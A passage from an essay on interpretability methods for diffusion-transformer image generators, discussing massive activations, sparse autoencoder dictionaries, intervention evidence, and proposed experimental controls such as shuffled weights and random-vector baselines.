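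Diffusion transformers have massive activations too, but they are arranged differently. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (2025) reports that in FLUX they occupy two fixed channels at every image position and vary little relative to their average. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) finds that their size depends mainly on the denoising step and hardly on the text.

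An SAE's offset can absorb a nearly constant value, so the distortion may be mild in a dictionary trained on a single step. A dictionary trained across many steps is more likely to be distorted, because the value changes with the noise level and adds variance. Shabalin and colleagues found that a few dozen directions account for most of the variance in FLUX.1. The distortion could also affect Xu and colleagues' dictionary, which reconstructs almost perfectly while using few features. Recomputing its reconstruction score without the dominant directions would show how much of the remaining variance it captures.

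### Twelve channels that carry the picture?

The few components that determine the output might be the massive activations themselves. In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) ranked the channels of five image generators by the size of their average value. Zeroing the top channels at every layer and step sharply reduced picture quality, while zeroing the same number of bottom channels had little effect.

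That control does not account for the size of the disturbance, because zeroing a channel with a large average disturbs the network far more than zeroing one with an average near zero. Replacing each top channel with its average would show whether the channel's variation matters or only its average value.

Two other results are more informative. Grouping image positions by their values in the top 12 channels of FLUX.2-klein separated the main subject from the background. The intersection over union was about 0.5 at the best layer, compared with about 0.2 for the bottom 12 channels, and random channels fell in between. Copying the top channels from one generation into another moved the second picture towards the first prompt but left much of it unchanged.

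Copying replaces one natural value with another, so it avoids the problem with zeros. But Turri and colleagues copied the channels at every denoising step, so they also copied part of the unfinished picture, as happened with the heads copied in Qwen-Image. The result shows that the channels can transfer content, but it doesn't show that 12 of them are enough to determine the whole image. *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers* (2025) links the same kind of activation to fine detail instead.

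### Sparse sums and what the network computes

Even a dictionary that passes every test so far might describe the activations without describing the computation. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues that methods that split up the activations of one layer at a time tend to find features of the activations rather than the features the model uses in its computations.

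*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* illustrates this with a network that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features will learn one for each combination, because then only one feature is active at a time, whereas separate features for colour and shape would need two. This sparser description is wrong, and it would also undercount the active components, giving one where the network uses two.

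Sparsity doesn't always favour combinations, because separate features can be sparser when there are many possible values and several are active at once. The activations alone don't show which version the later layers use. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* goes further and argues that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations.

The best reply comes from intervening on the activations. Changing an activation along a direction the network ignores would not affect the output, so an edit with the expected effect is evidence that the network uses something along that direction. One commenter on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* makes this point and suggests using such tests to distinguish features of the model from features of the data.

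Researchers have made many successful edits in image generators. *SAeUron* (2025), for example, suppresses concepts in Stable Diffusion by multiplying selected features by a negative number and leaving the others unchanged. *SharedSAE* (2026) concludes from such work that sparse features can support precise localization and intervention.

That conclusion is reasonable, but weaker than the claim that the network computes with those features. Adding a "red square" feature makes a picture redder even if the network has separate variables for red and square, because the feature contains both. Another reply in the same discussion concedes that steering gives some signal about causes, but asks how anyone could tell a true feature from a similar one.

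Mazur and colleagues' ablation test gives some evidence that the components are the network's own. Their graphs partly predicted how features in the original FLUX.1 Schnell would respond, which a dictionary unrelated to the computation would be unlikely to do. But a transcoder could still learn "red square" as one feature even if the network represents "red" and "square" separately.

The number of components depends on how the network divides up red squares, though the division may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the network represents them.

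### Controls for an image generator

A convincing study would train the same kind of dictionary on a trained generator and on a copy with shuffled weights, a control Wang and Ponce used when they measured GAN directions, and would give both generators the same noisy photographs. If the dictionary reconstructs the shuffled network's activations equally well with equally few features, the sparsity comes from the photographs or the architecture. This comparison works for reconstruction but not for edits, because a shuffled generator can't produce recognisable pictures. Chen and colleagues' random activation is a narrower control because the generator keeps its trained weights.

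Editing experiments should compare trained features with random vectors of the same length, added at the same positions and steps. The random vectors should also be drawn with the same spread as real activations. Otherwise many will point in directions that the network barely uses, and the comparison will favor the trained features. If the study picks the best of 18,432 trained features and the best of ten strengths, it should also pick the best of 18,432 random vectors and the best of ten strengths.

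Comparing dictionaries trained with several seeds would catch some that the usual scores don't detect. Even if two near-random dictionaries of the kind that Korznikov and colleagues built learned the same feature, their versions of it would typically have a similarity of only about 0.36, well below the 0.7 needed for a match. The comparison should exclude dominant directions and test whether matching features have the same effect on the picture. It could also check whether the spaces that the features span match, since they might do so even when individual features don't.

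Finally, the researcher should choose the features and strengths on one set of prompts, write down what each edit will and won't change, and then test those predictions on other prompts. Some tests should use combinations missing from the training data of both the dictionary and the generator. If both were trained on red squares, blue squares and blue circles but no red circles, the researcher can take the activation for a blue circle, subtract the "blue square" feature and add the "red square" one. A generator that processes colour and shape separately should produce a red circle.
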